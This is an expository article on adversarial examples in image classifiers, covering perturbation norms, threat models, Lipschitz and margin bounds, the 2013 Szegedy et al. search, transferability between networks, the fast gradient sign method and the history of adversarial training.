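# Adversarial examples as a test of local stability in neural networks, and the training defences against them

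## What an adversarial example is and how local stability is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the correct label has not changed. In the usual illustration, an image classifier (a neural network that sorts pictures into categories) correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Someone then adds a faint pattern of noise, and the classifier labels the new picture a wombat, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers first reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2013. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, puts the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000.

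Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. The changed input lies within a stated distance of the original. Both inputs belong to the same class according to a "ground-truth classifier", which stands for the way a human would label them. The model classifies the original correctly and the changed input incorrectly. The second condition matters because a change could turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a model that then answers "8" has made no mistake.

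Adversarial examples matter for security, since an attacker would like a malware detector to pass a malicious program as harmless. Searching for them also measures how a learned function behaves close to its data, and it does this much better than random testing because it looks for failures directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

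### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier is a function from one list of numbers to another. For an image, the input list holds the pixel values, and the output list holds one score, called a logit, for each class. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a graph of simple operations, most of which are of two kinds. The first kind multiplies its inputs by constants, called weights, which are set during training, and adds another constant. The second applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

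The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Temperature changes how confident the answer looks and leaves the answer itself alone. Take two classes with logits 5 and 1. At T = 1 the first class gets about 98.2%. At T = 20 it gets about 55%, and it still wins.

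The loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This is about 0.018 in the 98.2% case and 0.60 in the 55% case. Training calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The same calculus can be applied to the picture while the weights are held fixed. This gives the input gradient, whose entries are the rates at which the loss changes with each input value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly makes the model's answer worse. Anyone who has the weights can therefore compute which way to change every pixel to increase the loss, using a single backward pass through the network. These directions are reliable only for small changes, because the gradient itself changes as the picture does.

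### How small is small

To call a change small one needs a way of measuring it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use, each of them a norm of the difference between the two images:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ at all, however much they differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in every value, add up the squares, take the square root.
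- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. The most common budget is 8/255 in L-infinity. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). A budget of 8/255 allows every value to move up or down by as much as 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the full range, which is hard to see. If every value starts at least 8 steps from either end of the range, each has 17 permitted settings. That makes 17 to the power of 3,072 possible images, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

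An L-infinity budget and an L2 budget can each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 that the L-infinity budget allows gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well above the L2 budget of 0.5 that is also common for images of this size. With that L2 budget, an attacker could change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

Four collections of labelled images supply most of the test cases:

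- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size in a hundred classes.
- ImageNet: much larger photographs, in the usual version with 1,000 classes.

RobustBench limits perturbations to 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for both CIFAR sets, and to 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. Much smaller changes can fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, to mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

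None of these norms matches human vision well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change in L2 but invisible to the eye. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues defend testing with norm-bounded changes because a model that fails under such a tight restriction will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom, and because a precise restriction at least makes claims comparable.

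### Threat models and scores

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is a description of the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the network. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier, since they succeed if any of the targeted ones does. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware detector fails at its job when it passes a harmful program, whereas flagging a harmless one is only a nuisance.

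White-box access gives the attacker the whole model, including its weights, while black-box access allows the attacker at most to send inputs and see the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises earlier papers for using the same label for different settings, and recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Most research on defences goes further and assumes white-box access. This is cautious but reasonable, because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, create images that fool it, and often fool the original with the same images.

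A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is, ideally, the percentage it classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. In practice, researchers report the percentage still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which is at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those 9,000. Clean accuracy is 90% and measured robust accuracy is 50%.

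### Slope and margin

Counting failures is one way to measure stability. Another is to look at how steep the function is. A Lipschitz constant is, in the plain wording of *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), a bound on a function's slope: if the constant is k, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most k times that distance. A global constant has to hold everywhere, including for inputs that look like television static. The local constant is the more useful one for a question about a particular image. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, define it around an input x₀ as the largest value of

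‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖x − x₀‖

over all other inputs x in a stated neighbourhood. It is the most the output can change per unit of input change, and the figure means nothing until someone has named the norm and the neighbourhood.

Whether a small change to an image can flip the answer depends on the winning class's lead as well as on steepness. If the top logit exceeds the highest of the others by 4, and this lead can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, then moving the image by a distance d leaves a lead of at least 4 − 10d. That is positive when d is less than 0.4, so no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the answer. In general, the safe distance is the lead divided by the lead's Lipschitz constant. Petersen and Zech prove this for two classes, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives it for any number of classes and a family of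 norms.

The slope bound has to hold across the whole neighbourhood. If the figure of 10 has been established only out to a distance of 0.25, the guarantee stops at 0.25. The bound must also apply to the gap itself. If it applies to the list of logits as a whole, the gap can change faster than the bound, because one logit may fall while another rises. For L2 distance, Luo and colleagues derive a correction factor of √2, which shrinks the safe distance from 0.4 to about 0.28. For L-infinity the factor is 2, which shrinks it to 0.2.

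High confidence therefore doesn't show that a model is stable. Multiplying every logit by ten raises the gap from 4 to 40 and moves the softmax probability closer to 1, but it also raises the slope from 10 to 100, so the safe distance is still 0.4.

The bound works in only one direction, because a steep function may still have no adversarial example near a given image. For ReLU networks, Petersen and Zech also give a partial result in the other direction. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is exactly linear on each one. Suppose the network has two classes and the sign of its output gives the answer. If the piece around an image is large enough, and the image is far enough from anything a person would label differently, then an adversarial example is certain to exist at a distance only slightly greater than the size of the output divided by the length of its gradient. They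 also show that for any finite training set, some ReLU network labels every training image correctly and has no adversarial example within half the shortest distance between two training images of opposite classes. Ordinary training may never find such a network, and the guarantee does not extend to new images.

A reliable value for the slope is hard to get in practice. Multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid global bound with little computation, but the bound is loose and can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Luo and colleagues also describe exact local methods, which work only on small networks, and CLEVER, which estimates the local slope from gradients at sampled points. Those points can miss the steepest spot, so the estimate is not a guaranteed bound.

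Avant and Morgansen used their local bound to prove that, for one image and a small CIFAR-10 network, no change shorter than 0.0042 in L2 could alter the classification. Their global bound gave 0.00039. The nearest adversarial example that their gradient-based attacks found was at a distance of 2.6, about 600 times the local figure. The true threshold for that image lay somewhere between 0.0042 and 2.6.

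### What an attack can prove

An adversarial example proves that the model is unstable at that point, no matter how the attacker found it. Anyone can check the example by running the model on it once and looking at the picture.

A failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because the attack may have started in the wrong place, taken steps of the wrong size or stopped too early. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tests an MNIST model that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples made against the model's current weights). It reports a robust accuracy more than 22% lower than the figure for the same model from PGD, the standard attack that takes many small gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack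 works, which a list of failed attacks cannot establish, however long it is. With some defences, a failed attack is even weaker evidence because of gradient masking: the defence makes the input gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Showing that a model is stable at a point requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a given distance alters the model's answer. The margin bound is the simplest kind. In the invented case above, where measured robust accuracy was 50%, certificates for 3,000 of the 10,000 images would place the true figure between 30% and 50%. Finding the exact figure is unrealistic for large models, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Croce and colleagues ranked models by the upper end of the range alone, because certificates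 often understate robustness badly, especially for models not trained with certification in mind, while good attacks usually come much closer to the true value.

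## The 2013 search that found the instability

Before 2013, part of the case for deep networks was that they could recognise inputs far from their training data, such as a familiar object from an unfamiliar angle. It was assumed, but not stated, that they would also do well very close to the training data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made this assumption testable and found that it failed in every network they studied. They formulated it as the claim that, for a small enough radius ε, any image within a distance ε of a training image gets a high probability of the correct class. The assumption was natural because a change too small to see hardly ever changes what an image shows.

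### Searching for the nearest wrong answer

Take an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and choose a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

where f is the label the network gives. The trouble is the condition on the label. A label jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

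minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss here measures how far the network is from answering l, so lowering it pulls the answer towards the wrong label. The number c sets the price of changing the image. The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose a wrong label l and a value of c.
2. Starting from the original image, adjust the pixels to lower the whole expression. The method for this was L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and so takes better steps than one that follows the gradient alone. The "box-constrained" version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.
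3. When the optimiser stops making progress, check whether the network now answers l.
4. Try other values of c, looking for the smallest change that still produces l.

If c is too high, change is so expensive that the network still gets the resulting image right. If c is too low, the network answers l, but the image has changed more than it needed to. (The paper describes a search for the smallest c that works. In the formula as printed, the largest c that works gives the smallest change.)

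The search would find the true minimum distance if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the distances the search finds are only upper limits on the true minimum distances.

Attacks of this general kind were already about ten years old. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen wording changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began with deep networks.

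The closest forerunner is Biggio, Corona and colleagues' *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), first published in 2013. They used gradient descent to alter a malicious file so that a detector gave it a lower "malicious" score, while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original. One detector counted keywords in the structure of PDF files. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. A linear support vector machine, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts, missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers without access to the detector could train their own copy on 100 files and do almost as well.

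Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade in these tests only because of unintended gradient masking: their score was almost flat away from the decision boundary (the surface where the answer changes), so gradient descent had almost no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, evasion became much more successful. Szegedy and colleagues' new finding was that changes too small to see could defeat some of the best image classifiers of the day.

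### Searched changes and random noise

Most of the measurements come from small networks trained on MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the square root of the average squared change across the 784 pixels. For each network, they recorded the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. For comparison, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images.

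| Network | Training error | Test error | Distortion for 0% accuracy | Error under noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| 100-100-10 | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
| 200-200-10 | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

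The 100-100-10 network has two layers of 100 units followed by ten outputs, one per digit. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Here, its internal layer fed a simple classifier.

A distortion of 0.058 was enough to make the 100-100-10 network misclassify every image. That is about 15 of the 255 steps between black and white, or an L2 distance of about 1.6. Noise of 0.1, which is 1.7 times as large, caused no errors. The other error rates under noise are close to those each network already had on clean training images, so the noise did little or nothing there either. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51%.

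The linear model with very strong weight decay required the largest distortion, 0.14, but it also misclassified a fifth of the test images. The distance to the nearest error means little without the model's accuracy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, mention the extreme case of a classifier that is perfectly stable because it gives every input the same answer.

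The search worked on photographs too. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, was a convolutional network, so its early layers applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Szegedy and colleagues changed correctly classified photographs until AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The researchers chose the published examples at random rather than selecting the most successful ones. They also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, trained on about 10 million unlabelled YouTube images.

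A change to an image brings it closer to the decision boundary only to the extent that it points straight at the boundary. A search can put a change's whole length into that direction, while random noise spreads its length over all 784 dimensions. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and 1.6 away, which is roughly the average distance for digits and the 100-100-10 network. Noise of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of about 2.8, but its typical push in any one direction is 2.8 divided by √784, or 0.1, a sixteenth of what is needed. Noise of 0.3 per pixel did cause 5% errors, more than this arithmetic allows for an average image, presumably because some images lie much closer to the boundary.

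To change a classifier's output, random noise generally has to be about √d times as long as the smallest change found by searching, where d is the number of input values. For ImageNet photographs the factor is about 400. Fawzi and colleagues proved the √d relation for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small. *Robustness of classifiers* also covers attackers who can search only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. They need a change √(d/m) times as long as the minimum. With 1% of the dimensions to search in, that is only ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

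They checked the formula on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with m as low as a hundredth of d, and the average lengths were within 10% of the prediction. In one demonstration, they searched only among combinations of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The resulting faint lettering changed the network's answer without visibly changing the picture.

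This agreement is indirect evidence that the boundaries really are close to flat near the data, and it tells against the picture that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind. They described adversarial examples as "pockets" of low probability. They guessed that the pockets might be like the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line almost never hits although some lie arbitrarily close to every point. But beyond a nearly flat boundary there is a wide region of wrong answers. Noise fails to reach it because almost all of its length goes in other directions, however large the region is. (A rival explanation, that networks behave too much like linear functions, came with the one-step attack.)

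### Other networks make the same mistakes

Overfitting might still explain the instability. A network with many weights could memorise quirks of its training images, and the search could be finding inputs where those quirks cause wrong answers. If so, a different network should fail on different inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues tested each MNIST network on the adversarial images made for the others. Images made for the 200-200-10 network caused a 20.3% error rate in the 100-100-10 network, and images made for the 100-100-10 network caused a 6.6% error rate in the 200-200-10 network. Noise of 0.1, which is larger than either distortion, caused no errors in either network. Some of the other high error rates are weak evidence that adversarial images carry over between networks. For example, the linear model with very strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the images made for the 100-100-10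 network, but it misclassified about the same share of clean images.

The stricter test used networks trained on different data. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three networks. A and B, which had different layer sizes, learned from the first half. C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. All three had about 2% error on the clean test images. The table gives each network's error on test images changed to fool one of the three, first with the smallest change that worked and then with the same change enlarged to 0.1.

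| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to fool A (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Changed to fool B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Changed to fool C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

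Networks A and C shared no training images, yet changes made to fool A, once enlarged, also fooled C 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. Quirks of one training set can't explain that. Something about the task, the data as a whole or the training method must lead separate networks to make the same errors, and the leading explanation is that they learn shared features.

The training images do matter, though. Enlarged changes transferred between A and B at least 96% of the time, but between either of them and C at most 50% of the time. The smallest changes transferred poorly between every pair of networks, as one would expect, because they take an image only just across one network's boundary and fail if another network's boundary is even slightly further away.

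### Networks with random weights

Another difficulty with the overfitting explanation is that a network can be unstable before it has learned anything. Mathematicians had already proved this for fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the proof to convolutional networks, including those with ReLUs, but gave no way to find the examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gave a way to find them and proved that they exist closer to the original input.

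Their theorem concerns a network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. It assumes that:

- the weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution, as is standard at the start of training;
- the depth stays fixed as the input grows;
- the number of channels (values per position) doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next;
- the nonlinear function in each layer is smooth, which allows smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

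Under these conditions, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output, and the length of the step doesn't grow with the number of input values, N. The length of the input grows roughly as √N if most of its values are not close to zero, so the change is of order 1/√N relative to the input. This bound can't be improved much, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of about that size.

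The argument again depends on the ratio of lead to slope. With high probability, the output for a given input is at most a and its gradient has length at least C, where a and C are constants. The gradient also varies by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, so the slope stays at least 2C/3 over that distance. Following the gradient downhill that far lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative.

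The theorem establishes that the architecture and the usual starting weights are enough to produce instability. It covers only networks with random weights, where the output can change sign but there is no correct answer for it to match. It also does not cover ordinary photographs, because the constants in the proof require far more channels than the three in a colour image. Whether training removes the instability is a separate question, and for deep networks the evidence is mostly experimental. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained networks, but those networks have only two layers.

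### Bounding the slope layer by layer

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to locate the instability inside AlexNet. They used the global slope bound, which is the product of each layer's largest stretch factor. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, that factor is the matrix's largest singular value. ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, never increase a distance, so they don't increase the product. Normalisation layers have factors of their own.

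The factors for the five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for the three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. Since the first factor is above 1, a small difference can start growing in the first layer. The product of all eight factors is about 790,000. With that bound on the slope, a lead of 10 between the top two logits guarantees that the answer stays the same only for input changes of size up to about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound doesn't show that any adversarial examples exist, and they suggested penalising the factors during training.

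Such a product can be far larger than the slopes found at real photographs. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated a product of about 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. They then computed the actual steepest slope at each of 500 photographs, and the largest was 1.44. For GoogleNet, a deeper network, the product was almost 10 trillion.

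They give two reasons for the gap. The product assumes that each layer receives the input difference it stretches most, but the previous layer may be unable to produce that difference. The product also treats ReLUs and max pooling as leaving distances unchanged, although they usually shrink distances.

Zou and colleagues also compared a million random pairs of photographs. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.0073, about 200 times smaller than the steepest local slope. Random pairs miss the steep slopes, much as random noise does, because the difference between two unrelated photographs rarely points in a steep direction. The steep slopes also hold only very close to each image. Still, moving a photograph in the steepest direction by about 1% of its length as a vector was typically enough to change AlexNet's answer, in one case from "king snake" to "loggerhead turtle".

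### The first adversarial training

The mistakes that a search finds in a network can be used as training data. Computer vision already had a similar practice, hard-negative mining, which gives extra weight to examples that a model gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples for a 100-100-10 network and mixed it into the MNIST training set. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples made against the current network.

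Training on adversarial examples brought test error on MNIST below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. On the 10,000 test images, adversarial training made about 40 fewer mistakes than weight decay alone and about 10 fewer than dropout. The error improved only when adversarial changes were made to each layer's outputs as well as to the pixels, and the layers above were trained on those changed outputs. Changes in the higher layers seemed to help most.

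These are error rates on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues gave no figure for how well the retrained network resisted a new search, so the experiment is evidence that training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the network became harder to fool. The method was also slow, because each new example required its own optimisation.

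## One-step adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced Szegedy and colleagues' slow optimisation with a single step that requires one backward pass through the network. They derived the step from a new explanation of the instability, which is that neural networks behave too much like linear functions.

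### Small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the score the most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. If there are n values and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε.

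The same sum applies to a network's loss, as long as the loss is close to linear around the image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, has an input gradient whose entries are all either 0.001 or −0.001. At a budget of 8/255, changing one value can raise the loss by only about 0.00003. If every change has the same sign as its gradient entry, the total is 3,072 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.096. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by √3,072 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.0017. That is about 55 times smaller, and the loss is as likely to fall as to rise.

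A rise of 0.096 in the loss would lower the network's confidence in a correct answer from 98.2% to about 89%, so it would still classify this image correctly. With two classes and a linear loss, the gradient entries would have to average about 0.007 for the attack to succeed.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close to linear because designers build them that way to make them easier to train. A ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero.

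### The one-step attack

Let g be the input gradient at an image x with correct label y. For a small change δ,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε and appears in only one term, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, and δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) achieves it. The attack is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input value by the maximum permitted amount, using the sign of the loss gradient to choose the direction that should increase the loss. If the loss is linear within the permitted range, no other permitted change raises it more. For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the FGSM step is exactly the worst case. One such model had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, which rose to 99% after an FGSM step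 of 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used a budget of 0.25 on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the range from black to white is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel was originally close to black or white. On ImageNet, a step no larger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit pixel changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph.

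The success of such a crude attack is evidence for the linear explanation. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along its FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly, and the network misclassified the digit over long stretches of the path. This is further evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' view that adversarial examples lie in pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that separate networks often make the same mistake on the same image because each resembles the linear classifier one would get from the same data. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored reference points, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time.

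### Training on one-step examples

A cheap attack made it practical to create new adversarial examples at every stage of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixed loss:

α · loss(x, y) + (1 − α) · loss(x′, y)

Goodfellow et al. set α to 0.5 and recomputed x′ as the weights changed. To a first approximation, the adversarial term in the loss penalises the size of the input gradient. Adversarial training reduced the clean test error of a maxout network on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.782% over five runs with it.

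The larger network also misclassified fewer FGSM images, with an error rate of 17.9% compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Its confidence in its mistakes still averaged 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size did not give similar protection, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel. Networks trained this way misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, depending on the type of noise.

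The 17.9% figure comes from the same attack that produced the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried FGSM images made for the original network, which gave 19.6%, but they did not try any attack with more than one step.

### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that the linear argument considers only the attacker's effect on the score, which grows as an image gains pixels. The score of the unmodified image grows too, so the attacker need not gain any advantage. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The enlarged digits held almost no new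 information, though, so the test shows only that a larger number of inputs isn't enough by itself to make a classifier easier to fool.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes for which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning the right half from black towards white, which would change a person's answer too. They also pointed out that even on MNIST, the change that fools a linear classifier is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it, while the changes that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise.

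Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the input space. Suppose the images are dots on a sheet of paper, with one class on the left and the other on the right. A boundary that stands upright along the line between the classes is far from most of the dots. If the boundary is tilted about that line until it lies almost flat, it still crosses the paper in the same place, so every dot keeps its label. But the boundary is now just above or below each dot, and a short step off the paper would cross it.

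Real data vary slightly even in their low-variance directions. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the classifier's boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction relabels only 0.2% of the points but cuts their typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. They attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier without enough regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) uses the low-variance directions to fit its last few training images.

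This is more compatible with the linear explanation than the dispute suggests, because both work with a flat boundary. The attacker's gain depends on all the weights, while the lead on an ordinary image depends mostly on the weights in directions along which images vary. Large weights in the other directions therefore help the attacker a lot but add almost no accuracy.

Adversarial examples in deep networks are harder to attribute to overfitting, because they transfer between networks with no training images in common, and because Daniely and Mehalel proved that networks with random weights can be unstable too. Tanay and Griffin's mathematics also covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends their idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. This would explain why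 adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to realistic images.

### Label leaking

The first sign that one-step training could go wrong came from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which reports that models trained on FGSM images were much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and a single step leaves a simple, predictable pattern, so a model can learn to infer the label from the pattern. The paper calls this label leaking. It counts a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

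Label leaking disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label, and the paper recommends using the model's predicted label instead. Label leaking had also occurred in the 2014 MNIST classifier, but too rarely for anyone to notice.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that using the true label causes label leaking, because its experiments showed the same effect without the true label. For some small perturbation budgets, a step meant to raise the loss lowered it slightly. The paper argues that leaking can happen in any network trained on one-step examples. When the model is right, the predicted label is the true label, so switching to the predicted label removes less information than it seems to.

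*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found the same weakness in two large ImageNet networks and several MNIST models trained on one-step examples. They had overfitted to that attack and remained vulnerable to other simple ones. Images made to fool an undefended network often fooled them too. The paper proposed generating some of the training examples with other networks, so that the model being trained could not influence the attack's outcome.

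### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training had a poor reputation until Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that a small change could make it work. They started each attack from a random point within the budget, took one FGSM step, and clipped the result back to the budget. Some of the versions they tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 failed completely against the multi-step attack PGD.

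| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

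Wong and colleagues reached 45% in six minutes by using as few epochs (passes over the training data) as possible. They could check the method more strictly on small MNIST networks, where a solver could compute exact robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, it was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, they described the two methods as equally effective, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was still more than four points ahead.

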